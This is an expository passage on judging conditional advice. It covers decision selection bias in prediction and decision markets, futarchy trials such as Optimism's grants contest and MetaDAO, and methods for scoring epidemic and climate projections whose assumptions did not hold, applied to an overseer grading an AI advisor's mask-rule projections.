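In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares conditional prices to observational studies, which also have trouble separating causes from correlations. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), shows that the problem doesn't depend on anyone having secret information. Its example is an American election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, with a market on whether North Korea will attack the United States with a nuclear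 weapon. In it, everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states.

| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's leader stays in power, attack | 1 state | 1 state |
| North Korea's leader stays in power, no attack | 1 state | 1 state |
| Rebels overthrow the leader, no attack | 1 state | 2 states |

In each of the seven possible states of the world, the winner makes no difference to whether there is an attack, so the risk is two in seven whoever the voters choose. But an attack happens in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so the conditional prices are 33 cents for Clinton and 25 cents for Bush. Voters who followed these prices would elect Bush, even though electing him would not lower the risk.

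Anders_H told readers that the problem arises if the leader's fate becomes clear after people trade but before the election. If traders already knew the leader's fate when they traded, the two prices would be equal. An exchange could also run separate markets for each possible fate and combine the results, but the number of markets doubles with each additional yes-or-no factor, and people may disagree about which factors matter.

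### The two coins

Dynomight's best-known example has two coins, each with its own market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. When trading ends, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price and pays $1 per share if it lands heads. Everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. With no further information, coin A is the slightly better pick.

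Now suppose that a day before trading ends, the organizer reveals what kind of coin B is. Someone who bought a share in B for 80 cents before the announcement cannot end up worse off because of it.

| Coin B turns out to be | Chance | Coin that the organizer flips | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| always heads | 59% | B | gains 20 cents |
| always tails | 41% | A | gets 80 cents back |

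At any price below $1, the buyer gains if B is good and gets a refund if B is bad. Traders should therefore push B's price towards $1 while A's stays at about 60 cents, although they all know A has the better chance of landing heads. B's price is an accurate estimate of how often B lands heads when the organizer flips it, but not of the chance that B would land heads if somebody flipped it today.

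Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, set up these markets to see what people would do. B quickly rose to about 90%. Another user opened further markets tied to the two coins to try to fix the discrepancy, but it remained.

B's price may have stayed below 100% because traders weren't certain that the better coin would win. Hanson allows for this by supposing that the organizer flips the wrong coin a share α of the time. The price of B before the announcement is 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]. A price of 90 cents would fit an expected error rate of about one in seven. If the error rate were one in two, the choice between the coins would no longer depend on what kind of coin B was, and B would trade at the correct price of 59 cents.

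Bailey's test was only one play-money market, designed to produce the bias, but it shows that ordinary traders find and follow this incentive. The prices were correct by the end because everyone knew what B was by then. Someone who waited for the final prices, then flipped B if it was good and A otherwise, could expect heads 84% of the time. The people at risk are those who act on early prices.

### Price, then information, then decision

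Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says he has been discussing it since 1999. He says it occurs only when traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody uses that information to decide. He advises market designers to avoid this sequence.

The information can also come from what the decision maker privately knows. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. In a simpler version with invented numbers, the company's shares will be worth $102 if the board dismisses the chief executive. If it doesn't, they will be worth either $90 or $110, with equal chances, and only the board knows which. The board keeps the chief executive only when the shares will then be worth $110, so the conditional prices are $110 for keeping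 and $102 for dismissing. But given what the traders know, the shares would be worth $100 on average if the chief executive stayed, so dismissal is the better choice. The board isn't harmed, but a committee that used the two prices to judge advice to dismiss would wrongly conclude that the advice was bad.

Hanson's first remedy is to let people with the decision maker's information trade in the market, or to publish that information. For the mask rule, officials who had seen the latest hospital figures would trade on them, and the prices would reflect the figures before the department decided. But outsiders may be reluctant to bet against people who know more than they do.

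Hanson would have decision makers announce a decision just before they make it, so that traders needn't worry about information that might come out in between. If the decision is determined by the prices, he would measure them over a short period known in advance and pay traders extra for information just before that period.

When nobody knows the best time to decide, Hanson would hold a market at each possible moment and add waiting as a third option. In the coin example, before the announcement, flipping B now would be worth 59 cents, flipping A now 60, and waiting 84 if it cost nothing. The high price traders paid for B was mostly the value of waiting to find out. This remedy suits conditional recommendations because "keep the rule unless a vaccine arrives" is partly advice about which news to wait for.

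The last remedy is to make some decisions at random, like the lottery that keeps a single advisor honest in the previous section. In one version, the decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, tosses a coin to choose the policy. Traders can bet on what will happen in that case, and because the coin chooses the policy, their prices can't be affected by anyone's reasons for choosing it. Since adopting bad policies at random can do serious harm, Hanson suggests on Overcoming Bias that a futarchy should instead randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept.

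A reader of that post asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the decision being random, and it seems that they would. If the government approved half of a hundred proposals and a lottery then rejected two or three of those, the other 50 rejections would be ordinary ones, and a price for "what happens if we reject this" would mostly reflect them. A separate market for lottery rejections would solve the problem, because those proposals had also won approval and can be fairly compared with the ones that went ahead.

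### How much each side has shown

Dynomight answered the point about timing with a second case, in which the bias lasts until the market closes. Coin B's nature is secret, and every day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, trading ends at once and the organizer flips the coin with the higher price. On a 2, the organizer reveals B's nature. On any other number, nothing happens. Trading is therefore equally likely to end before or after the announcement. A buyer of B now bears a risk, but only half the time, so the fair price is 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5), or 74 cents. If trading ends before the announcement, the organizer flips B, the worse coin.

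With these numbers, the coin the market picks is only one percentage point worse, but it could be 17 points worse, because B's price stays above A's 60 cents as long as B has at least a 43% chance of being the good coin. Hanson agrees that prices just before the decision are badly wrong in this case, and he offers the "wait" option as the solution, which works if the decision maker really can wait.

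Other critics of Dynomight's argument pointed out that a trader can't treat a high price as good news if the trader's own purchase caused it. Suppose the organizer will flip a coin only if the price of a bet on heads ends above 50 cents, and most people think the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. It may be sensible to buy at 45, since the price will pass 50 only if somebody has learned something favorable. But a trader who accidentally pushes the price to 51 just before the close should sell. Dynomight accepts this for somebody who knows they are the last to trade. The objection limits how much the bias can influence the decision when no news is coming, but it doesn't help in the daily draw case, where buyers of B offset their losses with gains after an announcement.

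Dynomight also argues that no payment formula can solve the problem. The proof compares two sets of beliefs that differ only about what happens when the bets are cancelled. For example, suppose coin C has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of being an ordinary fair coin. If the organizer announces which it is before the market closes, a fair C will lose to A and everyone will get a refund. Under any formula that returns traders' money when the coin loses, they therefore have reason to pay the same for C as for B, even though C would land heads almost 80% of the time if flipped today, compared with 59% for B.

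The proof applies to markets that cancel bets because the price is too low. It doesn't apply when a lottery determines which bets count, an approach Dynomight has recommended since 2022. In that version, everybody gets a refund if a 20-sided die lands on 1 to 19, and a coin toss makes the decision if it lands on 20.

In January 2026 another critic went further and argued that no payment scheme can make traders reveal a policy's effects while letting a government act on what they reveal. The central example is a plan to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Suppose that national welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, that the two are equally likely, and that building the bull lowers welfare by 5 in either case. If traders expect the bull to be approved in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, they will treat approval as evidence that times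 are good.

| Welfare that traders expect | If the market approves the bull | If it rejects the bull |
|---|---|---|
| Approval unrelated to the economy | 70 | 75 |
| Approval in 80% of good times, 20% of bad | 85 | 60 |
| The same, with 5% of decisions made by coin toss | 84.25 | 60.75 |

In the second row, the bull wins by a wide margin, and the traders' belief about when people build bulls is partly self-fulfilling. The third row shows that making a few decisions at random hardly helps if the same bets cover both random and ordinary decisions.

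This bias could occur even when the market alone makes the decision, the case Hanson's remedies are supposed to make safe. But the model assumes the link between approval and the economy instead of deriving it from how people would trade. If traders learned from each other's bets that times were good, both prices would rise towards 100, and the bull would lose by 5. The bias therefore depends on traders still having a lot to learn from one another when the market closes. The critic grants that it shrinks as traders become better informed, but replies that people need markets most when information is scattered, which seems right. But the general claim about payment schemes is too strong. If bets count only when a lottery makes the decision, the prices do estimate effects, and the government can act on them the rest of the time. The critic's objections to that arrangement are mostly about manipulation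 and cost.

Both camps agree that the bias exists and that random decisions remove it. They disagree about how often it would matter, and there is very little evidence on that. Hanson calls it rare after drawing versions of his chief-executive example with different relationships between the two share values, but nobody knows how often real decisions resemble each version. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that bets at Ford on whether customers would like a new car feature, if the company tested it, were far too optimistic at low and middling prices. The 2026 critic suspects decision selection bias, arguing that traders took Ford's willingness to test a feature as a good sign. But that bias should leave prices accurate for the features that Ford does test. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also learned that some features never reached customers and that Ford may have cancelled those bets, so the case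 is weak evidence either way.

Manifold's users also played rock-paper-scissors against a fellow user, choosing each move by its price in a decision market, and won four games to three. Someone choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time.

### Conditions that will probably fail

Even an unbiased market needs traders, and a trader earns little from a bet that will probably be refunded. Suppose the council wants to know what would happen if a vaccine arrived and the department then took the less promising action. With the numbers used earlier, only one such bet in a hundred will count. If a trader notices that a share priced at 50 cents is worth 80, the expected profit is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 cents, about what 50 cents would earn in eight weeks in a savings account paying 4% a year. Traders therefore have little reason to correct a price that is wrong by 30 percentage points.

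*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* recommends replacing refunds with linked shares like the four in the table at the start of this section. This frees most of the money. A share that pays only if the vaccine arrives, the department takes the unlikely action and the hospitals cope would cost half a cent instead of 50 cents. But the trader still expects to make only 0.3 cents per share, so they would have to buy more than 30,000 shares at that price to earn $100 for a day's research.

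A sponsor could pay to attract traders. *No futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes cancelling 99.9% of markets and making the decision at random in the other 0.1%. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which chooses the action that would be the best news.) A sponsor who would normally spend $10,000 would have to offer $10 million, but would get it back 999 times in 1,000. The post estimates that an insurer could take on that risk for little more than $10,000. Commenters doubted this, partly because setting aside $10 million for eight weeks costs about $60,000 at 4% a year. The author replied that an insurer with many clients needn't set aside the full sum for each. Another commenter suggested running 1,000 markets on different questions and letting only one count, so that the same money could back them all.

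Rare settlement also makes manipulation cheaper. Suppose that the council's markets count 1% of the time, that a coin toss then picks the action, and that the department otherwise follows the higher price 80% of the time. A mask seller who stands to gain $1,000 from the rule can expect to gain up to $792 by propping up the price for keeping it. The seller's bets have only a 0.5% chance of counting, so this is worth doing even if the seller would lose $158,000 when they count. Other traders could profit by betting against the seller, but only if they are willing to risk similar sums for an equally small chance of being paid. Defenders reply that everyone would bet 1,000 times as much. This works on average, but it requires traders who dislike risk to accept much larger possible losses.

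Most betting money currently goes to other kinds of bets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (January 2026) lists questions about the American intervention in Venezuela that prediction markets could usefully answer, such as whether an attempt at nation-building would work or backfire. It notes that many of these questions are conditional, slow to settle or hard to judge, and that betting companies have little reason to solve these problems when sports betting is so profitable.

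### A contest over grants

The organization behind Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, tested futarchy on a real decision in 2025. It wanted to give grants to projects that would attract deposits to its group of networks. A decision market and the organization's usual grants council each chose five projects from the same 22, and every project chosen received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. Forecasters bet play money on the growth in deposits over the 84 days from March 20 to June 12. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* counts 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

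| | Market's top five | Council's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both | Rocket Pool, SuperForm | Rocket Pool, SuperForm |
| Chosen by one | Balancer & Beets, Avantis, Polynomial | Extra Finance, Gyroscope, Reservoir |

Deposits in the market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. Most of that gap came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market's list included the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst of all those chosen. The two lists differed by three projects each, so this is weak evidence that the market chose better. It suggests, though, that 430 people with play money, most of them new to Optimism's decisions, didn't choose much worse than the council.

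The comparison may also have been unfair to the council. One member complained that the council had received little more than a list of names, when its strength is examining detailed plans. The member suggested a random selection as a better control. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its normal process.

The forecasts were poor. Traders predicted that the market's five projects would grow by about $239 million in total, but the true figure was roughly $200 million lower. Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, but showed no deposits under the official definition, apparently because people had confused two ways of counting them. Optimism offers several explanations for the overestimates: traders used play money and so lost nothing real on bad forecasts, the starting amount of 50 million play tokens may have anchored their estimates, and some participants may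 have been trying to win grants for their favorites. The fifth- and sixth-ranked projects both had forecasts of $41.2 million, so a grant of 100,000 tokens depended on a difference of less than 0.1%. The tenth-ranked project was only $4 million behind them.

The contest's forecasts also couldn't show what difference a grant would make, because forecasters estimated how much each project would grow with a grant but not without one. A project that was already growing fast would get a high forecast even if the grant made no difference. Optimism's follow-up, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, compared projects just above and just below the cut-off, using daily figures from before and after the grants. The grants at first seemed to increase deposits, but once the analysis allowed for each project's earlier growth, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The sample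 of five funded and seventeen unfunded projects is too small to rule out a useful effect. However, Butter, the company that ran the market, went well beyond this evidence when it later wrote that the contest had "produced" $22.5 million in deposits, against $2.5 million for the council's selections.

### Trials with real money

The Uniswap Foundation, which had helped with Optimism's contest, ran its own version with real money in July 2025. Traders could bet on four lending services, Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus, from July 7 to July 11, with a $100,000 grant at stake, according to the foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets launch for Unichain lending protocols*. Morpho won (*Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1*, 2025), and its market was to settle thirty days later.

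Traders have a reason to be careful when they bet real money, but their bets still can't be checked against outcomes that never happened. Euler forecast in its grant application, *Unichain growth CFM 1*, that its deposits would rise from $184 million to an average of about $230 million if it got the grant. Morpho got the grant instead, so nobody can tell whether Euler's forecast or the traders' price for Euler was accurate.

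MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, has gone furthest in using prices to make decisions. It serves DAOs, organizations whose members hold tokens and govern themselves through software. For each proposal, traders bet on what the organization's token will be worth if the proposal passes and if it fails. As Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* explains, the proposal goes ahead automatically if the "pass" price averages at least 3% more than the "fail" price over the trading period. MetaDAO once destroyed some of its own tokens on this basis, against the wishes of the team that ran it.

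Averaging protects against a last-minute burst of buying, but it partly restores the sequence that Hanson warns about. If trading lasts a week, traders set the early prices before several days of news, which then affects the decision through the later prices. Hanson's short measuring period is easier to manipulate, because a manipulator has to hold the price up for less time.

At least one trader has made a serious attempt to manipulate such a market. According to MetaDAO's founder, quoted in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, a trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price, then spent $250,000 trying to push the proposal through. Other traders bet against him, and it failed. That is encouraging, but it is a single case told by somebody with an interest in the platform. The discount was also easy for traders to recognize as a bad deal,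 and they might be slower to spot a subtly bad health policy.

Use of these markets has grown from a small base. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* put MetaDAO's total trading at $2.26 million since a new version launched in May 2024. By October 2026, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. These figures measure only adoption. DAOs have an advantage over a city council because their token price is a publicly visible measure of outcomes. But a DAO that rejects a proposal never learns what its token would have been worth if it had accepted.

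Approval doesn't guarantee that anyone carries out the proposal, either. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes somebody who offers to do useful work for a DAO, buys enough shares to keep the price for passing high, and plans to do the work only if other traders bet heavily against the proposal. If few do, the proposal passes, and the proposer can take the payment without doing the work. The price then reflects the value of a DAO that pays for the work and receives it, but the bets stand as long as the proposal passes, whether or not the work is done.

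## Scoring past projections whose assumptions did not hold

If a conditional market's condition fails, nobody learns whether its price was accurate. Epidemiologists and climate scientists have tried to learn more from similar cases. They project what would happen if vaccination or emissions followed a certain path, and when actual conditions differ somewhat, people still want to know whether to trust the next projection. Epidemiologists have scored their projections after discarding the periods in which the assumptions failed, while climate scientists have rescaled theirs to account for the conditions that occurred. An overseer could try either method on advice that a city only partly followed.

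### Two errors that can cancel

Suppose the AI system in the mask-rule example projected that weekly admissions would average 240 if the department kept the rule in clinics and schools, and 300 if it dropped the rule. The department kept the rule only in clinics, and admissions averaged 260. The first projection was 20 too low, but it assumed the rule would cover both clinics and schools.

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split a gap like this into two parts:

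projection − actual outcome = (projection − outcome under the stated condition) + (outcome under the stated condition − actual outcome)

The first bracket is the model error, a mistake in the conditional claim. The second is the scenario error, which arises because the condition did not hold. The table compares three systems that made different projections of average admissions under a full rule, assuming the true figure would have been 220.

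| Projection for the full rule | Gap from the actual 260 | Model error | Scenario error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| 240 | −20 | +20 | −40 |
| 260 | 0 | +40 | −40 |

The system with the largest model error matches the outcome exactly, while the one with no model error looks worst. Howerton and Lessler suggest adding the absolute values of the two errors, which gives 40, 60 and 80 here.

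They argue that model error matters most, because people make decisions by comparing the scenarios in the projections. But the 220 is a counterfactual outcome, so a grader has to estimate it or find cases where the scenario error is small enough to ignore.

### Keeping the weeks that came close

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, asked teams of modelers to project cases, hospitalizations and deaths up to a year ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two assumptions about one factor with two about another. For example, one round combined assumptions about whether booster vaccination would be wide or restricted by age with different assumptions about new variants that evade immunity.

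In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) classify six of the hub's first 17 rounds as pairing a decision with an uncertainty. These rounds are laid out like the four-cell table for the mask rule, with the action on one side and the exception on the other. They are mainly meant to show whether the better decision changes with the uncertain factor, as an advisor claims it does by saying "unless".

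The hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023), Howerton, Contamin and colleagues graded the projections by narrowing them down in three steps.

1. They dropped every week after a variant that the scenarios had not foreseen passed 50% prevalence nationally. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
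2. They dropped the last 29 weeks because a main source of outcome data had stopped in March 2023. This left 292 weeks.
3. For each remaining week, they kept the scenario whose assumptions were closest to actual vaccination rates and to later studies of the variants. In 173 weeks they could not choose between two scenarios, so they kept both and gave them equal weight.

They ended up with 31% of the scenario-weeks (a scenario-week is one scenario's projection for one week). Unforeseen variants cut short seven of the 14 rounds, and the scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks (median 16).

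The graders then checked how often the outcome fell inside the 95% interval, the range that should contain it 95% of the time if the scenario holds. For weekly cases, a typical single model's intervals contained the outcome only 40% of the time. The hub's ensemble pooled the teams' probabilities after trimming the extremes, and its intervals contained the outcome 79% of the time. The figures for hospitalizations and deaths were similar. Some of the misses probably came from the remaining differences between the chosen scenario and reality, so the 40% figure may make the models look slightly worse than they were. But the same differences affected the ensemble, so the gap between 40% and 79% is good evidence that single teams were far too confident.

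A modeler could cover every outcome by giving very wide intervals, so the graders also used a score that penalizes width. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, and lower scores are better. Suppose a system projects 150 to 250 admissions. It scores 100 if the outcome is 240 and 100 + 40 × 10 = 500 if the outcome is 260. A system that projects 100 to 300 scores 200 either way. The hub's version combines the scores of 11 such intervals with the error of the median.

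On this score, the ensemble did 46% better for cases than a projection that nothing would change. It did 48% worse than forecasts that other modelers made only four weeks ahead, but those forecasters usually had much newer data. Howerton and colleagues warn that their selection could also have favored the scenarios. The hub had four attempts at each week and the graders picked the most realistic one afterwards, while the forecasters had only one.

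The ensemble performed worst when cases, hospitalizations or deaths were rising, which is when a health department most needs help. It identified only 24% of those periods.

### What the discarded weeks hide

If the models were accurate and the graders had picked the right scenarios, the weeks they kept should have had the best scores. Of 42 comparisons, one for each of three outcomes in each of 14 rounds, this happened in 24. In the other 18, projections with less realistic assumptions, or from weeks after the assumptions had failed, did at least as well. Howerton and colleagues take this as a sign that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, like the third system in the table above.

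The selection also favors the modelers by removing the weeks with the biggest surprises. That seems fair for the hub, because its coordinators designed the scenarios with health officials and the teams, and nobody could have described the Omicron variant in advance. It is less fair when an AI advisor writes its own exceptions. If the system advises keeping the mask rule "unless admissions fall below 200" and a new variant then makes the masks useless, the missing exception is a fault in the advice. An overseer who discards those weeks should at least report their number with the score.

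In two rounds in 2021, the hub made reasonable assumptions about how easily the Delta variant would spread, but the ensemble still got the timing and size of the wave wrong. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people changed their behavior during a quiet early summer. Because the assumptions about Delta's spread were about right, an overseer can attribute more of this error to the models.

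A broad condition is less likely to fail but can be harder to check. From the 13th round on, the hub included hypothetical immune-escape variants in its scenarios, so the graders no longer had to drop weeks because of an unforeseen variant. But they had no data to show which assumption about those variants was closer to the truth.

The graders had a similar problem with measures such as masks and distancing. Several early rounds included assumptions about these measures, but the graders could find no good data on how well people complied or how well the measures worked, so they treated the different assumptions as equally realistic. An overseer who wants to grade the mask-rule advice would need someone to measure compliance while the rule is in force.

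The method also can't grade a projection for an option that nobody took. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* describes the hub's 19th round, in which one of the five scenarios assumed no vaccination. That scenario is useful for estimating what vaccines achieve, but it will never be the closest to reality, so a grader would always discard it. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on the contrast between scenarios and that their evaluation does not test this contrast.

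An overseer who uses this method should choose scenarios by how closely their conditions, rather than their projected outcomes, matched what happened. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, deliberately did the opposite with projections from the European hub, giving more weight to individual simulated epidemics that had matched the data so far, whichever scenario they came from. With 31 weeks of data, this reduced the typical error score by 23%, but with less data it often made little difference. *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* uses a similar approach for flu. Reweighting can keep an old set of projections useful, but using it to grade advice would reward the system that projected 260 admissions for a rule the city never fully had.

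### Dividing the warming by its cause

A climate projection combines a model of the physics with an assumption about forcing. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. A modeler may understand the physics well and still misjudge how much coal people will burn.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), collected projections published from 1970 to 2007. They left the newest out of their main count because ten years of data were too few to judge it, which left 17. For each one, they compared the projected and observed temperature trends and then compared what they call the implied transient climate response:

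implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is roughly the warming that would accompany a gradual doubling. Hausfather and colleagues calculated this result for each projection and for the real climate over the same years, using a regression to estimate how much temperature rose per unit of forcing.

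For example, suppose a model projected warming of 0.30°C per decade with forcing rising by 0.60 W/m² per decade, but temperature actually rose by 0.20°C per decade and forcing by 0.40 W/m². The projected warming was 50% too fast, but the ratio of warming to forcing is 0.5 in both cases, so the implied response is also the same, at 3.7 × 0.5 = 1.85°C. The error came from the emissions assumptions rather than from how the model represented the climate's response.

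When comparing trends alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. When comparing the implied response, 14 were consistent, as five projections became consistent and one stopped being so. The table shows some of the skill scores. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than assuming no warming.

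| Projection | Skill on temperature trend | Skill on implied response |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C (drastic cuts) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

James Hansen and colleagues called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible of their three scenarios. It overestimated warming by about 54%, partly because its forcing rose 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Correcting for the forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21) accounts for a bit more than half of the overestimate. The model's response was still roughly 20% too strong, although that is within the uncertainty.

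The average skill did not improve, because some of the oldest projections lost as much as the later ones gained. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, but the oceans slow the warming, so the models' response was too strong. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The two mistakes cancelled out and produced good temperature trends. Rescaling exposes such mistakes, so it can lower a projection's score as well as raise it. Mitchell's projection scored lower after rescaling, even though its temperatures had been almost exactly right.

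The rise from 10 to 14 is less impressive than it looks, though, because a projection can be consistent just because the uncertainty is large. Manabe's 1970 projection is one of the 14, but its skill on the implied response could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94.

### Where the division breaks down

The same model produced all three of Hansen's scenarios, so its implied response should be about the same in each. Scenarios A and B pass the test, but Scenario C fails. In Scenario C, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000, while actual forcing kept rising.

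The formula assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, but the oceans take years to warm in response. Suppose forcing rises by 0.4 in one decade and then stops rising, while temperature rises by 0.2°C in the first decade and another 0.1°C in the second. The formula gives 1.85°C after ten years and about 2.8°C after twenty, although the physics has not changed. Hausfather and colleagues treat the Scenario C result as a limitation of their method rather than as evidence against the model. They expect proportionality to hold when forcing changes slowly and steadily, and in most of the projections, projected forcing rose no more than 1.3 times as fast as actual forcing.

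Patrick Michaels and Ryan Maue's 2018 article in *The Wall Street Journal* was one of several criticisms that well-known projections had predicted too much warming. Hausfather and colleagues reply that Hansen's Scenarios A and B and the first IPCC report overestimated warming mainly because the forcing they assumed rose too fast, by 97%, 27% and 55% respectively. All three projections are consistent with observations once the grader adjusts for the difference in forcing.

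That reply relies on the regression, which the economist Ross McKitrick criticized on the blog Climate Etc. in January 2020. McKitrick argues that temperature varies around a steady trend while forcing does not, and that regressing one on the other can make the results look far more precise than they are. McKitrick instead compared the year-to-year changes in temperature and forcing. The later models and the observations still did not differ significantly, but the range for the real climate's response ran from negative values to implausibly high ones. On this view, the agreement shows only that the records are too short to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

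A reader replied under the post that McKitrick's alternative treats temperature as a random walk, which makes no physical sense. McKitrick concedes that the alternative discards a lot of information. Forcing changes slowly while weather varies a lot from year to year, so an estimate based on yearly differences would have a very wide range even if warming were exactly proportional to forcing. McKitrick's criticism is a good reason to doubt that the published ranges should be so narrow, but it doesn't show that the models overstated the climate's response.

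McKitrick also removed the effects of El Niño and of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which lowered the observed warming trend since 1988 from 0.20°C to 0.15°C per decade. Scenario B's trend of 0.28°C per decade then looks clearly too high, but this comparison does not adjust for the excess forcing in Scenario B, so it does not refute the rescaled result.

### Discarding compared with rescaling

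Rescaling requires a trusted model of how the condition affects the outcome. Climate scientists have one, at least for slow changes in forcing. Discarding requires only the assumption that small differences in the condition do not matter.

But discarding projections makes it easier for an overseer to choose flattering cases, because the overseer has to decide how closely the assumptions must have held for a projection to count. Suppose four cities kept 95%, 85%, 75% and 60% of their mask rules, and the AI system's projections for a full rule missed by 10, 12, 40 and 5 admissions. The average miss is 11 if the overseer accepts cities above 80%, but 21 if the cut-off is 70%. Both cut-offs sound reasonable, and an overseer who has already seen the misses can pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

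Rescaling also involves choices, such as which temperature record or estimate of forcing to use. Hausfather and colleagues therefore used five temperature records and 1,000 estimates of past forcing, and reported the spread.

Howerton and Lessler recommend keeping only the closest scenarios when nothing better is possible, but in their simulated epidemics that method gave biased estimates of model error. They prefer to use natural variation between places. If some cities kept the whole mask rule, some kept half and some kept none, a statistician could estimate how admissions depend on the amount of masking. The overseer could then compare the AI system's projections with the estimated outcomes for a full rule and for no rule. This would also let the overseer grade the projection for the option a city did not take, which is impossible if that scenario is discarded.

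Another option is to run the model again under the conditions that occurred. Howerton and Lessler worry that modelers who know the outcome will adjust their answers to fit it. This may be easier to prevent with software. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (2026) assigns an AI agent to fit an epidemic model to an outbreak and then project the outbreak three months ahead, with and without an intervention. An overseer who saved that fitted model in January could run it again in March with the actual amount of masking. If the advisor is a language model answering in words, the overseer would have to save a copy and prevent it from looking up what had happened since. Telling it that the schools dropped their masks might still reveal that the winter was mild.

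An accurate re-run is weak evidence that the comparison behind the advice was accurate. Suppose two systems are re-run with half the rule in place, and both correctly project 260 admissions a week. The first had originally projected 240 with the full rule and 280 without it, while the second had projected 200 with the full rule and 320 without it. Both have zero error for the winter the city had, but the first system's projections imply that the rule prevents 40 admissions a week, and the second's imply 120. Howerton and Lessler therefore propose collecting the errors from many places and estimating how they change with the condition.

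### The mask rule, half followed

If the schools dropped their masks after the fourth week, an overseer using the hub's method would keep the first four weeks and discard the rest. The early weeks are the easiest to forecast, and many of the admissions in them would have happened whatever the department did, because people usually enter hospital some time after they are infected. If the department relaxed the rule because admissions were falling, the overseer would also discard the weeks when things went well.

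The exception makes this worse because it depends on the number being projected. Suppose admissions in four weeks were 180, 220, 190 and 230, an average of 205. If the overseer discards the weeks below 200 because the advice had lapsed, the remaining average is 225, and a system that correctly projected 205 appears to have been 20 too low. An exception such as the arrival of a vaccine would not distort the average in this way. If nobody can tell whether the exception happened in a given week, the overseer can score the projection both ways and report the range.

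Rescaling would use all eight weeks, but a straight line may fit an epidemic poorly. Suppose each infected person infects 1.2 others without the rule, 1.05 with half the rule (masks in clinics only) and 0.9 with the full rule, and each round of infection takes a week. A city that starts with 200 weekly admissions will have about 860 after eight weeks without the rule, 295 with half the rule and 86 with the full rule. An overseer who extended a straight line through the first two numbers to the full rule would estimate −270 admissions. Doing the same with logarithms, which suit growth that multiplies, gives 101, much closer to 86. The overseer has to know something about epidemics to choose the better method.

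The comparison between cities also has to allow for how severe each wave was. Without that adjustment, a straight line fitted to the hundred invented cities described earlier would make masks appear harmful.

An epidemic model could handle both problems, but only if nobody has already fitted it to the outcome in question. *Modeling the impact of adherence to U.S. isolation and masking guidance* varied the chance of infection between periods to help its simulation match Georgia's case counts. This is a normal way to fit a model, but if an overseer used a model fitted this way to the city's winter admissions, it might match them well even if it was wrong about masks.

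Howerton and Lessler advise writing the evaluation plan while designing the scenarios, so that nobody can adjust it later to improve the scores. For the mask rule, the committee would decide in January how to measure masking, how much of the rule a city must keep to count, and which other cities to use for comparison. Runge and colleagues add that designers can choose conditions that somebody can measure afterwards. For example, designers could replace "unless people stop complying", which does not specify anything to measure, with "unless fewer than half of pupils are wearing masks at the Monday count", which would be measurable if someone did the count.

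## Estimating from past decisions what the advice would have done

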